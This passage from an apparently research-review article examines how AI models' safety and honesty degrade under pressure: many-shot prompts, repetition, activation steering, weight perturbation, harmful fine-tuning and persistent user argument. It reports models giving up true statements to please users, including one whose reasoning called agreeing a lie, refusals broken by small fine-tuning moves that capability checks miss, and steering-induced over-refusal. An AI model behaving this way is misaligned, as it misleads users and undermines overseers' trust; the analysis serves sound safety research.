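They list other limits. The formula allows only two concepts, but a model may have several ways to respond to a real request. They used only one method to build steering directions, and steering had no clear effect on the behavior of some models, such as Phi-4-mini. Most of the models were small. Answering "yes" to a narcissistic statement is also very different from doing something harmful, so the results are better evidence about the shape of the curve than about danger.

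### Several formulas fit equally well

A good fit does not prove that a language model weighs evidence as Bayes' theorem prescribes. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) compared four formulas: a power law, a bounded power law, a logistic curve, and a Bayesian formula with no discount exponent. All four were fitted to seven Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. The tests covered reasoning, undesirable personas and harmful requests.

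Every formula's average error was between 16.0% and 16.8% of the mean probability, and most of the differences between formulas were not statistically significant. Arora and colleagues therefore say only that real models' behavior is compatible with Bayesian learning.

The choice of formula matters more for prediction, because formulas that fit the available data about equally well can diverge beyond it. Arora and colleagues trained small models on artificial data, fitted each formula to the first 5% of the points on every curve, and predicted the other 95%. The average error was 4.9% for the Bayesian formula, 6.2% for the power law, 8.1% for the logistic curve and 11.4% for the bounded power law. When they fitted the formulas to all the points, the errors were all between 2.7% and 2.8%. The Bayesian formula's better predictions are encouraging, but these were toy models in a setting where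 the Bayesian assumptions are close to true by design.

They also compared Llama-3.1-8B before and after the training that turns it into an assistant. That training lowered the starting probability of unsafe behavior (b in the notation above) but left the weight of the examples roughly unchanged, so the behavior still came back with enough examples. This agrees with the delay that Anthropic saw in 2024. Ackerman and Panickssery's result suggests that training can do more than delay unsafe behavior, at least when developers train specifically against long runs of bad examples.

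### When repetition stops working

In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested prompts of up to 128,000 tokens and found that, under some instructions, the rate of harmful replies rose, fell and rose again as the prompt got longer. The formulas above don't fit this pattern, because in all of them adding examples always pushes the model in the same direction.

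The belief-updating formula also implies that some finite number of examples will always be enough, since N^(1−α) has no upper limit. This depends on each example adding new evidence. In *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable*, Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested repetition without new evidence. After a question in the prompt, they repeated one sentence word for word up to 1,000 times, asserting a different answer from the one the model would have given.

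The outcome depended on the question. Some answers flipped almost at once and some only after many repetitions. Others never flipped.

This happens because the attention mechanism in a transformer, the type of network behind these models, computes a weighted average of information from earlier positions. Once copies of one sentence fill nearly the whole prompt, another copy hardly changes the average. The next layer then receives almost the same input, so its average hardly changes either, and so on through all the layers. Hu and colleagues prove that the activations at the end of the prompt approach a fixed limit as the repetitions increase, assuming among other things that the model can read a prompt of any length.

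The gap between the model's scores for the asserted answer and the original one also approaches a limit. Enough repetition will flip the model's answer if the asserted answer is ahead at that limit, but no amount will if it is behind.

The experiments support this fairly well. In six models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, 87% to 100% of the layers had settled after 1,000 repetitions by the loosest of three criteria, and 34% to 95% had by the strictest. Hu and colleagues used the models' activations to predict whether the answer would change, with an average accuracy of 80% to 86% depending on the type of change and the number of repetitions. But they took those activations after the models had read hundreds of repetitions, so the method cannot yet forecast the effect of a long prompt from a short one. The main tests used factual questions, and it is unknown whether refusals have similar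 limits.

Repetition can make a false answer much more likely even if the model's preferred answer never changes. Suppose that repetition can add at most 4 to the log-odds of a false answer. If the log-odds start at −3, they can rise to +1, which gives the false answer a probability of 73%. If they start at −6, they can rise only to −2, so the true answer remains more likely however much repetition is added. But the probability of the false answer still rises from 0.25% to 12%, which is too high for someone who can tolerate only a 1% failure rate.

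### The same examples in a different frame

The number of examples also matters less if the model treats them as something other than examples. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, gave models eight pieces of bad advice, on risky investments or extreme sports, and then asked 64 questions, most of them on other subjects. They presented the same advice either as an assistant's earlier replies or as documents to consult.

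For a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share of misaligned answers was 30 percentage points higher with assistant replies than with documents for the investment advice, and 32 points higher for the sports advice. The share with documents stayed below 1%. But when the prompt also told the model to continue in the manner of the investment documents, the share rose from 0% to 68%. Grok 4.1 showed a smaller gap between replies and documents, about 11 points for the investment advice, and several other recent models showed none.

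Liu and colleagues used eight examples throughout these comparisons, so they did not measure how behavior changes with the number of examples. Their result still shows that a threshold should specify how the examples are presented as well as how many there are. In the belief-updating formula, presenting text as behavior to continue seems to give each example more weight. A model that seems well short of the threshold when testers insert bad text as documents could therefore cross it when the same text appears as conversation history.

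A model can also produce the examples itself. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) studied long tasks made of simple steps and found that a model's own mistakes, once they are in the prompt, make further mistakes more likely. Asking the model to check its work did not fully solve the problem. Keeping only the most recent turns in the prompt helped considerably, but this is possible only when later steps don't depend on the turns removed. These were execution errors, not safety failures, but a model's unsafe replies might also make further unsafe replies more likely, even if no one else supplies examples.

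*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), a follow-up to that work, reports that this effect also occurred in larger models but disappeared when models reasoned at length before answering.

### More reasoning moves the threshold

The models in Bigelow and colleagues' experiments answered immediately. Many current models first write out a chain of reasoning, and developers can adjust how much computation they use for it. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, varied this amount in two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. In one set of tests, they gave the models arithmetic and mathematics problems, along with many examples that pushed them toward a particular wrong answer.

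More examples made the wrong answer more common. But for any fixed number of examples, its rate fell toward zero as the models reasoned for longer. In some tests the rate was low with very little reasoning, then rose before it fell, probably because the model needed some reasoning to follow the pattern in the examples.

Additional reasoning clearly helped only when the rule was unambiguous. It gave no obvious protection on requests where even human graders often disagreed about what counted as a violation, and with one set of rephrased requests the examples succeeded up to 25% of the time. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to the ambiguity of the task. A model that reasons carefully about a vague rule can still conclude that an answer is allowed.

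*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) found that longer reasoning also made open models more robust, but that the effect reversed when attackers could see the intermediate reasoning, because longer reasoning gave them more to exploit.

Long prompts may also make models reason less. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that two models reasoned more briefly about mathematics problems, and checked themselves less often, when the prompt contained a lot of extra text. Telling them to check everything again recovered part of the lost accuracy. However, Zaremba and colleagues found that most of their attacks did not noticeably shorten the reasoning, so the problem may depend on the model or the kind of text. Developers can watch for it because the length of the reasoning is easy to measure. A threshold for in-context examples holds only for the amount of reasoning at which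 testers found it, and a long enough prompt might change that amount during the test.

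## What happens when a model's internals are pushed harder?

In-context examples reach a model through its prompt. Anyone who runs a model on their own hardware can also disturb its internals, by steering its activations or changing its weights, the billions of numbers learned in training. Developers do both for ordinary reasons. Some steer activations to correct a model's behavior, and every round of fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) changes the weights.

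The linear shift in log-odds that Bigelow and colleagues found holds only for moderate steering strengths m. As steering gets stronger, the probability levels off, and eventually the model stops producing intelligible text.

### From little effect to saturation

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) steered three models toward refusing. They built 11 directions, each from a different kind of prompt that a model should decline, such as requests for help with a crime, questions with missing information, or questions that treat the model as a person. They then counted refusals on 100 prompts that the model should decline and on 100 harmless ones, where a refusal is called over-refusal.

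On Llama-3-8B, weak steering at a strength of 0.25 changed both rates by at most two percentage points in any of the 11 directions. At a strength of 2.5, nine of the directions made the model refuse at least 90% of each group.

Gemma-2-9B needed much larger strengths. At a strength of 10, it already refused 89% to 97% of the prompts it should decline, so that rate had little room to rise. The over-refusal rate shows more of how the model's behavior changes with strength, and the table gives it for four of the directions.

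| Direction built from | m = 10 | m = 30 | m = 60 | m = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with missing information | 20% | 38% | 47% | 88% |
| Questions that treat the model as a person | 24% | 38% | 66% | 97% |
| Harmful requests | 25% | 59% | 99% | 100% |
| Requests for professional advice | 29% | 82% | 100% | 100% |

Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions all work like one control knob, which turns refusal up for everything at once. The choice of direction mostly changed the wording of the refusals. For example, steering Gemma along the missing-information direction usually made it say that it didn't understand. The threshold for over-refusal also depended on the direction, even though every direction had the same length. Over-refusal passed 50% at a steering strength between 10 and 30 with the advice direction, but only between 60 and 100 with the missing-information direction.

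The start of the Gemma curve is uncertain. Joad and colleagues chose the prompts so that the unsteered model would refuse half of each group, which is hard to reconcile with over-refusal of only 20% to 29% at a steering strength of 10. The figures are more reliable for comparing steering strengths than for measuring the change from no steering.

### Models and questions respond differently

Steering strengths are even harder to compare between models. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce sycophancy in Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B by steering them toward critical roles: skeptic, judge and devil's advocate. They gave each model a philosophical question, a user's opinion on it and two possible answers, then measured the log-odds of the answer that agreed with the user.

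The curves were steeper on Qwen. A strength of 200 lowered its log-odds by 1.9 on average over the three roles, while a strength of 2,000 lowered Gemma's by only 0.6. Part of the difference arises because Qwen's activations are smaller at the steered layer, so the same strength is a larger push relative to them. Kelkar and colleagues therefore used a range of strengths ten times lower for Qwen, but they chose that factor by watching where the output broke down, so it corrects only roughly for the difference in activation size.

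Qwen also reacted more to pushes in general. Ten random directions at a strength of 200 lowered its log-odds by 0.76 on average, though the effect varied widely. On Gemma, random directions at a strength of 2,000 lowered the log-odds by only 0.15. So part of Qwen's steeper curve may have little to do with sycophancy.

Similar changes in average log-odds can flip different numbers of answers. On Qwen, the judge and skeptic directions lowered the average by 1.70 and 1.82, but the share of sycophantic answers fell by 4.4 percentage points with the judge and by 18.1 with the skeptic. The preferred answer to a question flips only when that question's own log-odds cross zero, so the number of flips depends on which questions' log-odds move.

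In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) found that some of this variation is predictable. Buchan asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct separately whether it agreed with each side of 25 topics, for example that cats are better than dogs and that dogs are better than cats. The lower of the two agreement rates measures how readily the model agrees regardless of what the user says. Buchan then steered the model toward disagreement at a strength of 2.

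Across 25 topics, those with a higher score before steering shifted further under steering (r = 0.88). The relationship was continuous, with no clear split between topics that shifted and topics that didn't. A line fitted to these topics also predicted the shifts on 12 new ones (r = 0.84), mostly to within 10% to 15%. One exception was the ethics of zoos, where the line predicted a shift of 72% and the actual shift was 24%.

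This is encouraging for testers, because they can measure the baseline score without touching the model's internals. But Buchan first had to steer the model on 25 topics to fit the line, and tested the new topics at the same strength. The result therefore predicts how the model will respond to a new question at that strength, but not at a higher one.

Before steering, the model agreed with the user 93% of the time on the sycophantic topics and 96% of the time on established facts, such as that the Earth is round. On the sycophantic topics, agreement fell below 50% by a steering strength of 0.5 and to 9% at a strength of 2. On the facts, it was still 72% at a strength of 2. Two sets of questions can therefore have almost the same agreement rate without steering but very different thresholds. The same method had less effect on Mistral-7B, where it lowered agreement on the sycophantic topics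 only from 96% to 85%.

### Broken output can look safe

Buchan treated 2 as the highest usable strength. At least 88% of replies contained a valid answer at strengths up to 2, but fewer than 68% did at 4. Above the usable range, a falling rate of bad answers may only mean that the model has stopped answering.

The clearest case comes from Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B to write insecure code and recorded how this changed its activations. They then added that change, multiplied by a factor m, to the original model's activations and gave the steered model 313 harmful requests, none of which came from the code data. One automated score measured whether each response was harmful, and another measured whether it was coherent, meaning that it made sense as a reply to the request. A clear refusal and a clear harmful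 answer can both be coherent.

The share of requests that got a coherent harmful answer rose from 0.32% at a steering strength of 1 to 8.63% at 2 and 37.38% at 2.5, then fell to 12.78% at 3 and 0% at 5. Testing only strengths 1 and 5 would have made steering look almost harmless.

At a strength of 5, the model had mostly stopped giving coherent responses rather than become safe again. All 313 responses were coherent at a strength of 1, but only 63 were at 3, and only 4 at 5. Many of the incoherent ones were repeated formatting marks or nearly empty text. Of the 63 coherent responses at a strength of 3, 40 (63%) were harmful, compared with 1 of 313 at a strength of 1. The requests that still got a coherent reply may not be typical of the rest, so 63% is not an estimate for all requests, but it gives no reason to think that the model's refusals had recovered.

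Cao and colleagues decline to call any of this a phase transition, and the numbers support their caution. In log-odds, the rates at strengths of 1, 2 and 2.5 are about −5.7, −2.4 and −0.5. The rise of 3.4 over the first full unit and 1.8 over the next half unit is close to a straight line, so an ordinary sigmoid could explain the steep increase. If the line had continued, the rate at 3 would have been nearly 80%, but it was much lower because the model lost coherence. Three points are weak evidence for any shape, especially when the first depends on a single harmful answer. Finding where the rate peaks would require testing more strengths between 2 and 3.

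The direction of the push matters as well as its size. Cao and colleagues repeated the procedure with secure code instead of insecure code. They steered only layers 22 to 25, at a strength of 3, and all 313 responses were coherent and none were harmful. With the insecure-code direction in the same layers, 23% of responses were coherent and harmful.

A breakdown can also look like a partial success, because a model that can no longer tell two answers apart picks each about half the time. Qwen chose the sycophantic answer 84% of the time without steering, so a drop to 50% would look like a large improvement. Kelkar and colleagues flagged results close to 50% for this reason. When Qwen was steered along the direction for a pacifist role at a strength of 500, it kept repeating one phrase and gave no usable answer to any of 16 simple factual questions.

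Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) say in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* that safety tests of steering often leave out coherence. They instructed Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B to be dishonest or dismissive, then steered them toward honesty and compassion. They scored the trait and coherence separately, and accepted a setting only if it kept at least 90% of the coherence of an unsteered model with good instructions.

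Constant steering worked at its best setting but was brittle. For compassion on Llama, steering layer 29 gave the best results, while strong steering beyond layer 30 severely damaged coherence. Even at accepted settings, where replies were fluent, constant steering lowered Llama's scores on tests of general ability. Llama's coherence also declined over the course of ten-turn conversations, so a strength that looks safe for one reply may be too high for a long exchange. Steering only the tokens whose activations looked misaligned caused less damage.

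When a test pushes a model's internals with increasing strength, testers should give each response one of at least three labels: safe and coherent, unsafe and coherent, or incoherent. If they drop the incoherent responses, they should also report how many remain, because a rate based on only four responses is unreliable.

### The safety basin

Researchers have also added random noise to models' weights to test how much a model can change before its refusals fail. This noise pushes the model in no particular direction.

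Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, tested four open chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For each model, they picked a random direction in the space of all its weights and moved the weights along it in small steps, for a total change of up to half the size of the weights. At each step, they gave the model 80 harmful requests and counted how many it failed to refuse.

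Peng and colleagues found that small changes to a model's internals left its refusals intact. Once the changes passed a certain size, which differed between models, refusals failed in what the paper calls a "sharp, step-like drop." They named the safe region around the original model the safety basin. Scores on exam questions, however, were highest for the original model and fell gradually as the changes grew.

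They summarized each basin with a metric called VISAGE. Each randomly changed model scores 100 minus the percentage of harmful requests it complies with, and VISAGE is the average score, leaving out models that comply with every request. If three changed models comply with 0%, 0% and 60% of the requests, for example, VISAGE is (100 + 100 + 40)/3 = 80. Because the metric leaves out models that fail completely, it describes the basin's depth more than its width. Width matters more for a safety margin, but Peng and colleagues leave measures of it to future work.

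VISAGE is a score meant to estimate how well a model's safety would survive fine-tuning. Llama-2-7B-chat scored 85 and Vicuna-7B scored 73. After fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, Llama-2 complied with 90% of 80 harmful requests and Vicuna with 95%. The scores ranked the models correctly, but the comparison covered only two, and the higher-scoring one still lost nearly all its safety.

The basin and its score also depend on the system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before a conversation. Without its usual system prompt, an early version of Mistral-7B scored 21 instead of 74.

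Incoherent output could distort these results too, but here it would make a model look dangerous instead of safe, because Peng and colleagues counted any reply without a standard refusal phrase as unsafe. They report that the models still wrote fluently where the failure rate was high, so a complete breakdown is unlikely to explain the drop in refusals.

### How large is the basin?

*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found basins for mathematics, coding and general knowledge as well as for safety, so the shape is not unique to refusals. Larger models had wider basins, and a model with half a billion parameters had a smooth curve instead of a basin. The safety basin was about as wide as the general-ability basin in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, but much narrower in a Mistral model.

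The sharp edge depends partly on the scoring. Chen and colleagues saw basins when they marked each generated answer right or wrong, but a smooth curve when they scored the probabilities the model gave to the answers. This is again the effect of all-or-nothing scores, though they argue it isn't the whole explanation. Inside the basin, the noise often changed an answer's wording but left it correct, so the model was doing more than repeating the same text with slightly less confidence.

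The size of a basin can be defined by the amount of noise added to the model's weights. Suppose we add to every weight a random number drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The model has a σ-basin if its average score with this noise is within a small tolerance of its original score.

Researchers can't test every direction, but a random sample supports a claim about most of them. For Qwen2.5-7B and noise of σ = 0.01, Chen and colleagues established with 99% confidence that more than 90% of random directions left the safety score unchanged. Such a claim doesn't need a huge sample, because if 10% of directions were harmful, 44 random draws would have just under a 1% chance (0.90^44) of missing them all.

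They also derived a guarantee for fine-tuning. Let p be the average safety score of the original model with noise of size σ in its weights. Suppose fine-tuning then moves the weights by a distance d, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every weight. With the same noise added, the fine-tuned model's average score is at least:

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The guarantee holds for any fine-tuning, including fine-tuning meant to do harm. It works because averaging the score over noise smooths it, so it can't change abruptly over a short distance.

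Chen and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B has an average safety score of at least 0.9 with noise of σ = 0.003. For those values, the formula gives:

| Distance moved, d | Guaranteed average safety score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 0.001 | 83% |
| 0.002 | 73% |
| 0.004 | 48% |
| 0.008 | 8% |

These distances are tiny. Changing each of 7 billion weights by one ten-millionth moves the model by about 0.008, which is enough to make the guarantee almost useless. Safety may still hold at that distance, because the formula gives a minimum and the real score may be far higher. The guarantee also covers only a model that runs with noise in its weights, and developers normally release models without that noise.

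Wider basins would give stronger guarantees, since doubling σ doubles the distance at which each guarantee holds if p stays the same. Chen and colleagues widened the basin of a small GPT-2 model by adding noise to its weights throughout pre-training, and the model lost less of its earlier ability during later fine-tuning. They have not shown this for safety training in a large model.

### Why random noise is a poor guide to fine-tuning

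The same calculation shows that a random test provides little information about a chosen direction. Noise of σ = 0.003 in 7 billion weights typically moves the model a distance of 0.003 × √7,000,000,000, or about 250. The model keeps an average safety score of at least 90% after random moves of that length, but the guarantee for a chosen move drops below 50% before the distance reaches 0.004, less than 1/60,000 of that length.

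Random noise spreads over billions of directions at once. However long the whole step is, its component along any one direction is typically only about 0.003. If a few directions are dangerous, noise hardly moves the model along them, but fine-tuning can move it mostly in those directions, because training makes whatever changes raise the probability of the new examples.

Chen and colleagues searched for the most harmful direction, and the smallest step they tried along it destroyed every ability they measured in all the models. The directions produced by real fine-tuning fell between this worst case and random noise. An official update of Qwen2.5-7B, trained on data like the original, moved in a direction about as harmless as a random one. The safe region was narrower along the direction produced by fine-tuning on a general instruction dataset. Ten steps of training on harmful examples produced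 a direction along which safety collapsed quickly, while mathematics, coding and general knowledge held up. Checking that a fine-tuned model is still capable would therefore not reveal the loss of safety.

In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call the safe region a "narrow safety basin." They defined the alignment direction as the difference between a chat model's weights and its weights before safety training. Llama-2-7B stayed safe when its weights were moved far along this direction, but a small move along the direction of harmful fine-tuning broke its refusals. The two directions were almost perpendicular.

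Yang and colleagues take this to mean that movement perpendicular to the alignment direction is the main source of danger, but that can't be the full explanation. In their own measurements, random directions were also almost perpendicular to it, and Peng and colleagues found that models stay safe when pushed in random directions. The harmful directions must be a small part of a very large perpendicular space.

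Restricting movement in that whole space still helped, perhaps because it blocks the harmful directions along with many harmless ones. When a tenth of 1,000 fine-tuning examples were harmful, ordinary fine-tuning produced unsafe replies to 17.6% of malicious requests. Adding a penalty on perpendicular movement reduced this to 4.0%, with the same 84.3% accuracy on the intended task. Peng and colleagues changed the data instead, mixing 100 safe examples with 100 harmful ones, and the models kept roughly their original refusal rate.

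## Do models give up true statements gradually or suddenly under argument?

Anyone can also pressure a chat model by arguing with it. Tang and colleagues let such arguments run for up to 25 turns and found no particular turn at which models tended to collapse. The risk was spread over the whole conversation, though it was mostly higher in the first ten turns. But within a single conversation, the collapse was often sudden.

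### A user who never gives in

Their benchmark, SPINE, has three participants. The target model answers a question that contains a mistake. A second model, Claude Sonnet 5, plays a user who sincerely believes the mistake and objects in one sentence per turn. Each objection responds to the target's latest reply and has to bring up something new. The simulated user may not concede, soften its claim or pretend to agree. It picks from 24 tactics: plain disagreement and 23 common fallacies, which appeal to credibility, logic or emotion.

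Claude Sonnet 5 also acts as the judge, scoring each of the target's replies from 0 to 4. A reply scores 4 if it states the correct position and rejects the false one. It scores 0 if it asserts the false claim as a general truth in the target's own voice, which counts as a collapse and ends the conversation. Apologizing, dropping the subject or accepting the claim for the sake of argument does not count as a collapse.

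One set of 100 questions is based on factual errors, such as the idea that traffic lights detect waiting cars by their weight. The other 100 are requests for advice that assume a stereotype about some group. The table gives the share of conversations that had collapsed by turns 5, 10 and 25.

| Model | Facts, turn 5 | Facts, turn 10 | Facts, turn 25 | Stereotypes, turn 5 | Stereotypes, turn 10 | Stereotypes, turn 25 |
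|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 93% | 97% | 41% | 54% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 76% | 92% | 30% | 46% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 62% | 74% | 9% | 15% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 45% | 65% | 0% | 10% | 20% |

None of GPT-5.6 Terra's 100 conversations on stereotypes collapsed in the first five turns, but 10 collapsed in the next five, so a five-turn test would not have detected them.

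All four models resisted argument better on stereotypes than on facts. Tang and colleagues suspect this is because developers explicitly train models not to endorse stereotypes but don't give them comparable training in defending a fact against someone who keeps disputing it.

The factual rates count a question as a collapse at turn 1 if the model never stated the correct position. Each commercial model had between two and eight such questions. Tang and colleagues also tested two chat versions of the small open model Olmo-3-7B, which failed 37 of the 100 questions in this way, so much of these models' 88% to 90% collapse rate reflects ignorance rather than the effect of argument.

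### The chance of failing next

These rates are cumulative, so seeing whether a model weakens as an argument goes on requires the hazard, or the chance of failing next. The hazard is the central quantity of survival analysis, which statisticians developed to study the time until an event, such as a death or a machine breakdown. If h(t) is the hazard at turn t, the share of conversations still holding after t turns is:

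S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

The method also handles censored observations, which are conversations that reach turn 25 without a collapse. For these, we know only that the threshold lies beyond turn 25. Leaving them out or counting them as collapses at turn 25 would make the model look weaker than it is. GPT-5.6 Terra's average collapse turn on factual questions is 14.7, but that figure was calculated as if every conversation without a collapse had ended in one at turn 25, so the true average must be higher.

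To calculate the hazard for a block of turns, we divide the new collapses by the number of conversations still running when the block began. GPT-5.6 Terra had collapsed in 25 factual conversations by turn 5 and in 45 by turn 10. That makes 20 new collapses among the 75 conversations still running, a hazard of 27%. The same calculation for all four models on factual questions gives:

| Model | Turns 1–5 | Turns 6–10 | Turns 11–15 | Turns 16–20 | Turns 21–25 |
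|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 86% | 43% | 25% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 52% | 38% | 33% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 34% | 21% | 7% | 7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 27% | 15% | 11% | 17% |

The table shows no common breaking turn. If there were one at turn 12, for example, the hazard would stay near zero through turn 10 and then jump to nearly 100%. Gemini comes closest to this pattern, with 42 of its 49 remaining conversations collapsing in turns 6 to 10, but about half of its conversations had already collapsed before turn 6.

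The later columns are based on few conversations. Gemini had only seven left after turn 10. GPT-5.6 Terra's last two figures come from 5 collapses among 47 conversations and 7 among 42, so the apparent increase at the end could easily be due to chance.

### Why the hazard can fall

A mix of easy and hard questions can make the hazard fall even if the model doesn't become more stubborn the longer it argues, just as it can make the success rate of repeated attempts level off. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of collapsing on each turn for half of its questions and a 2% chance for the other half, and that these chances never change. In the first five turns, 38% of the conversations collapse. In the next four five-turn blocks, 25%, 16%, 12% and 11% of the remaining conversations collapse. The hazard falls because the vulnerable conversations tend to end first. The hazard in Claude Sonnet 5's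 row of the table falls in much the same way.

If the hazard for each question stays constant, a mix of questions can make the overall hazard fall but never rise. A rise therefore means that the model became more likely to give way on at least some questions.

In two of the results, the hazard (the chance that a model gives in on a given turn if it hasn't already) rose after turn 5. Excluding the six questions Gemini got wrong from the start, its hazard on factual questions rose from about 15% per turn in turns 2 to 5 to about 32% per turn in turns 6 to 10. GPT-5.6 Terra's hazard on stereotypes rose from 0 in 100 to 10 in 100 over the same turns. Earlier objections may have added up, or the simulated user's arguments may have improved after a few replies. In both cases the hazard fell again after turn 10.

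Running the same question several times would show whether a model that gave up the true statement at turn 4 usually does so around that turn, or whether the timing is mostly random.

### Inside a single conversation

These averages can still hide sudden failures. In one published conversation, DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that traffic lights detect metal electromagnetically. It fully maintained this position on turn 9 but agreed on turn 12 that they use weight sensors.

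Tang and colleagues also counted "soft caves", replies in which the model has dropped the correct claim but not yet asserted the false one. Most collapses happened without a soft cave first, which suggests that models usually don't give way step by step. On factual questions, the four commercial models collapsed 309 times after turn 1, and the paper's counts imply that at least 223 of those conversations (72%) had no soft cave. On stereotypes, at least 107 of 158 (68%) had none.

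Smaller concessions were common. Across six models and both sets of questions, the score fell on 26% of the turns on which the user objected, but models often recovered. In all 26 factual conversations where Claude Sonnet 5 held its position to the end, its score had at some point dropped sharply or stayed very low for two turns. A falling score therefore does not reliably predict collapse.

The models also often seem to have still had the correct position in their reasoning when they abandoned it in their replies. For four models whose written reasoning was available, another model, Claude Fable 5, checked whether the correct position still appeared there at the turn of collapse. It did in 50% to 83% of factual collapses and in 65% to 89% of collapses on stereotypes, depending on the model. In the traffic-light conversation, DeepSeek wrote in its reasoning that agreeing would be a lie and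 that it would add a correcting note, but its reply left the note out.

Tang and colleagues take this to mean that the model chooses to please the user. Because written reasoning is not a complete record of what produces an answer, it is safer to conclude only that the correct information was usually still available when the model contradicted it. Checking afterwards whether a model can state the fact would therefore be a poor test of whether it will maintain that fact under argument.

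### A different user, a different threshold

How quickly a model gives up a true statement also depends on who is arguing with it. Tang and colleagues varied the simulated user but kept DeepSeek V4 Pro and the 100 factual questions the same.

| Simulated user | Collapsed by turn 5 | Collapsed by turn 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 with all 24 tactics | 50% | 92% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, with all 24 tactics | 46% | 75% |
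| Claude Sonnet 5 with only four tactics | 33% | 81% |
| Fixed script of four objections | 20% | not tested |

The fixed script produced a five-turn collapse rate less than half that achieved by an adaptive user. Temperature had little effect on DeepSeek, whose collapse rate by turn 25 stayed between 91% and 93% at four settings from 0 to 1.

The target's score fell most often when the user appealed to emotion. It dropped on 44.3% of those turns, compared with 25.6% for appeals to credibility, 21.6% for plain disagreement and 20.0% for fallacious logic. On factual questions, it dropped on 80% of turns with appeals to pity. Emotion may not have caused these drops, because the simulated user chose each tactic after reading the conversation and may have turned to emotion when the target was already weakening. Assigning tactics at random would show whether emotion was the cause.

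The scores depend on a judge that makes mistakes. Claude Sonnet 5 was the simulated user, the judge and one of the targets, so its own results may be biased. One person checked 100 of its verdicts on whether a reply had collapsed and agreed with 88. Because a conversation ends at the first score of 0, the chance that it ends in a false collapse grows with each reply. If the judge wrongly scored 1% of replies as collapses, 21% of conversations would end in a false collapse over 24 objections. That is as high as the collapse rates reported for Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra on stereotypes, and 100 checked replies are too few to rule out a 1% error rate.

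The strict definition of collapse has the opposite effect. In 41 of its 100 conversations about stereotypes, Gemini advised at least once that someone be treated differently because of their group, but 16 of those 41 conversations never counted as a collapse.

### Repeating an objection or improving it

*Jagged Judges* (2026), a study by researchers at Meta, separates the number of objections from their quality. Nine models judged, for example, whether a text was toxic or written by AI, and then faced up to ten turns of challenges to their verdicts. Most of the texts were borderline.

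When the challenger repeated one mild objection, the judges kept about 80% of their verdicts, and this share barely changed after turn 2. Claiming that other reviewers disagreed worked better at first, lowering the share to 73% after one turn, but the effect leveled off around turn 4. When a model adapted its arguments to the conversation, the share also started near 80% but kept falling, to about 50% by turn 10. The number of turns therefore measures pressure only if later turns add something new. A repeated message may have nearly all its effect in the first two turns, and a longer test of the same kind is weak evidence of what a more inventive user could do.

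The answer format changed how sudden the failures looked. Each judge gave either a two-way verdict, such as safe or unsafe, or a rating from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of verdicts that flipped and the share of ratings that moved substantially, usually by two points or more.

| Type of pressure | Two-way, turn 1 | Two-way, turn 10 | Rating, turn 1 | Rating, turn 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild doubt, repeated | 14.0% | 26.7% | 0.5% | 12.3% |
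| Counterargument, repeated | 19.4% | 24.0% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| Adaptive arguments | 30.5% | 54.5% | 10.2% | 44.5% |

*Jagged Judges* describes two-way verdicts as tending to flip on the first turn or never, and ratings as drifting gradually. This is about right for a repeated counterargument, where four-fifths of the flips present at turn 10 came on the first turn. It fits adaptive pressure poorly, because more than two-fifths of those flips came after the first turn. The scoring also causes part of the delay in the ratings, since a one-point slip doesn't count until the rating slips again.

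The study supports the idea that models give way more easily on some questions than on others. When the nine judges disagreed about a text before any challenge, their verdicts on it were more likely to flip under pressure. This held for all 84 combinations of task, answer format and type of pressure, with an average absolute correlation of about 0.59.

Where a correct label existed, 56% to 63% of flips under scripted pressure and 70% under adaptive pressure moved away from it. The rest moved toward it, so a judge that never changed its verdict would have kept some mistakes.

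### Does a sudden change of direction matter?

*Time-to-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) applied survival analysis to 36,951 turns with nine models from around 2025, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1. Each model faced up to eight scripted challenges to answers it had got right, so that giving up a correct answer wasn't confused with not knowing it.

They wanted to know whether abrupt or gradual changes in the user's messages do more damage. They converted each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and defined drift as the distance between one message and the next. They then added up the drift over the conversation to get the cumulative drift.

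A large jump from one message to the next was associated with a much higher hazard of failure. For GPT-4o, each additional unit of this drift multiplied the hazard by about 4.7. Cumulative drift appeared to protect models, lengthening the expected time to failure by a factor of 1.4 to 2.6. Li and colleagues suggest that models adapt when a conversation changes gradually.

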